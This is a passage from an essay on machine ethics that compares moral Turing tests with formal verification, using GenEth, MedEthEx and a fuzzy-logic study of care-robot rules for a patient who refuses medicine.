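Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study human-robot interaction at Tufts University, would stop judging machines by comparing them with people. In *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), they argue that tests based on imitation are vulnerable to deception and poor reasoning, and can reward a machine for behaving less well than it could. They prefer verification, in which designers build a system whose decisions explicitly follow norms that people can inspect, and then show that its reasoning reliably determines what it does.

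These criticisms don't apply equally to the Andersons' work. GenEth doesn't have to fool a judge, so deception would do little to help it. It could still reach the right verdict by poor reasoning, as MedEthEx's rival rules show. The third criticism applies in full, because a machine with better moral judgment than its panel would score lower when it disagreed with them. Yet the Andersons already provide much of what Arnold and Scheutz ask for, since anyone can read the Andersons' principle and a computer can check it against every possible combination of duty values.

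A panel judges a few dozen cases, while verification by proof can cover all the cases that a system's rules can represent, though it doesn't show whether those rules are right.

A small study shows how different the two questions can be. Abeer Dyoub and Francesca Lisi's *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* gives rules for a care robot whose patient refuses medicine, a dilemma adapted from MedEthEx. The robot rates the patient's mental state and the severity of the condition, works out the risk of physical harm, and then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again at once. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the severity is high" can be partly true, for example to a degree of 0.9.

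Dyoub and Lisi first checked the rules for structural faults and found no missing links, loops or duplicates. Then they compared the rules with a reference model that they had developed with experts. It included a factor that their own rules lacked, the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. The original robot accepted a refusal whenever the immediate risk was low. Under the reference model, it would try again later if the long-term consequences were moderate or serious. The structural checks could not detect this fault, because rules can leave out long-term consequences and still have no structural faults.

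Dyoub and Lisi added the missing factor and tried two examples, one of which passed. In the other, the experts expected the rules to support "try again later" to a degree above 0.7, but Dyoub and Lisi calculated only 0.64. Their own formula also multiplies by the rule's certainty of 0.8, so the result should be about 0.51.

The comparison with experts therefore revealed what verification had missed, although it was not fully independent. The reference model and the robot use the same three rules for estimating risk, so the comparison could not have revealed a fault in those rules. Dyoub and Lisi say that a reference model can come from experts, the public or the law, and that each source has limitations.

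The reference model also appears to conflict with MedEthEx. Under the reference model, a patient who is seriously ill but in a good mental state is at medium risk, so the robot should try again later. In MedEthEx's closest case, a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, and the right answer is to accept the refusal. Experts support both answers, and a designer could verify either set of rules without finding an error.

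Both approaches also depend on somebody choosing the right facts. In Stahl's example, someone pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. The push may be kind if a reckless skater is approaching, harmless if she asked for it, and murderous if a lorry is coming. Any real situation contains endless facts, and Stahl argues that no algorithm can decide in advance which ones matter. He was writing about the computers of 2004, and language models are now much better at picking out relevant details from a description. GenEth still receives its facts as a row of numbers. If the skater is missing from those numbers, the push will be wrong under a verified principle, and a panel of ethicists who read the same incomplete description will also condemn it.
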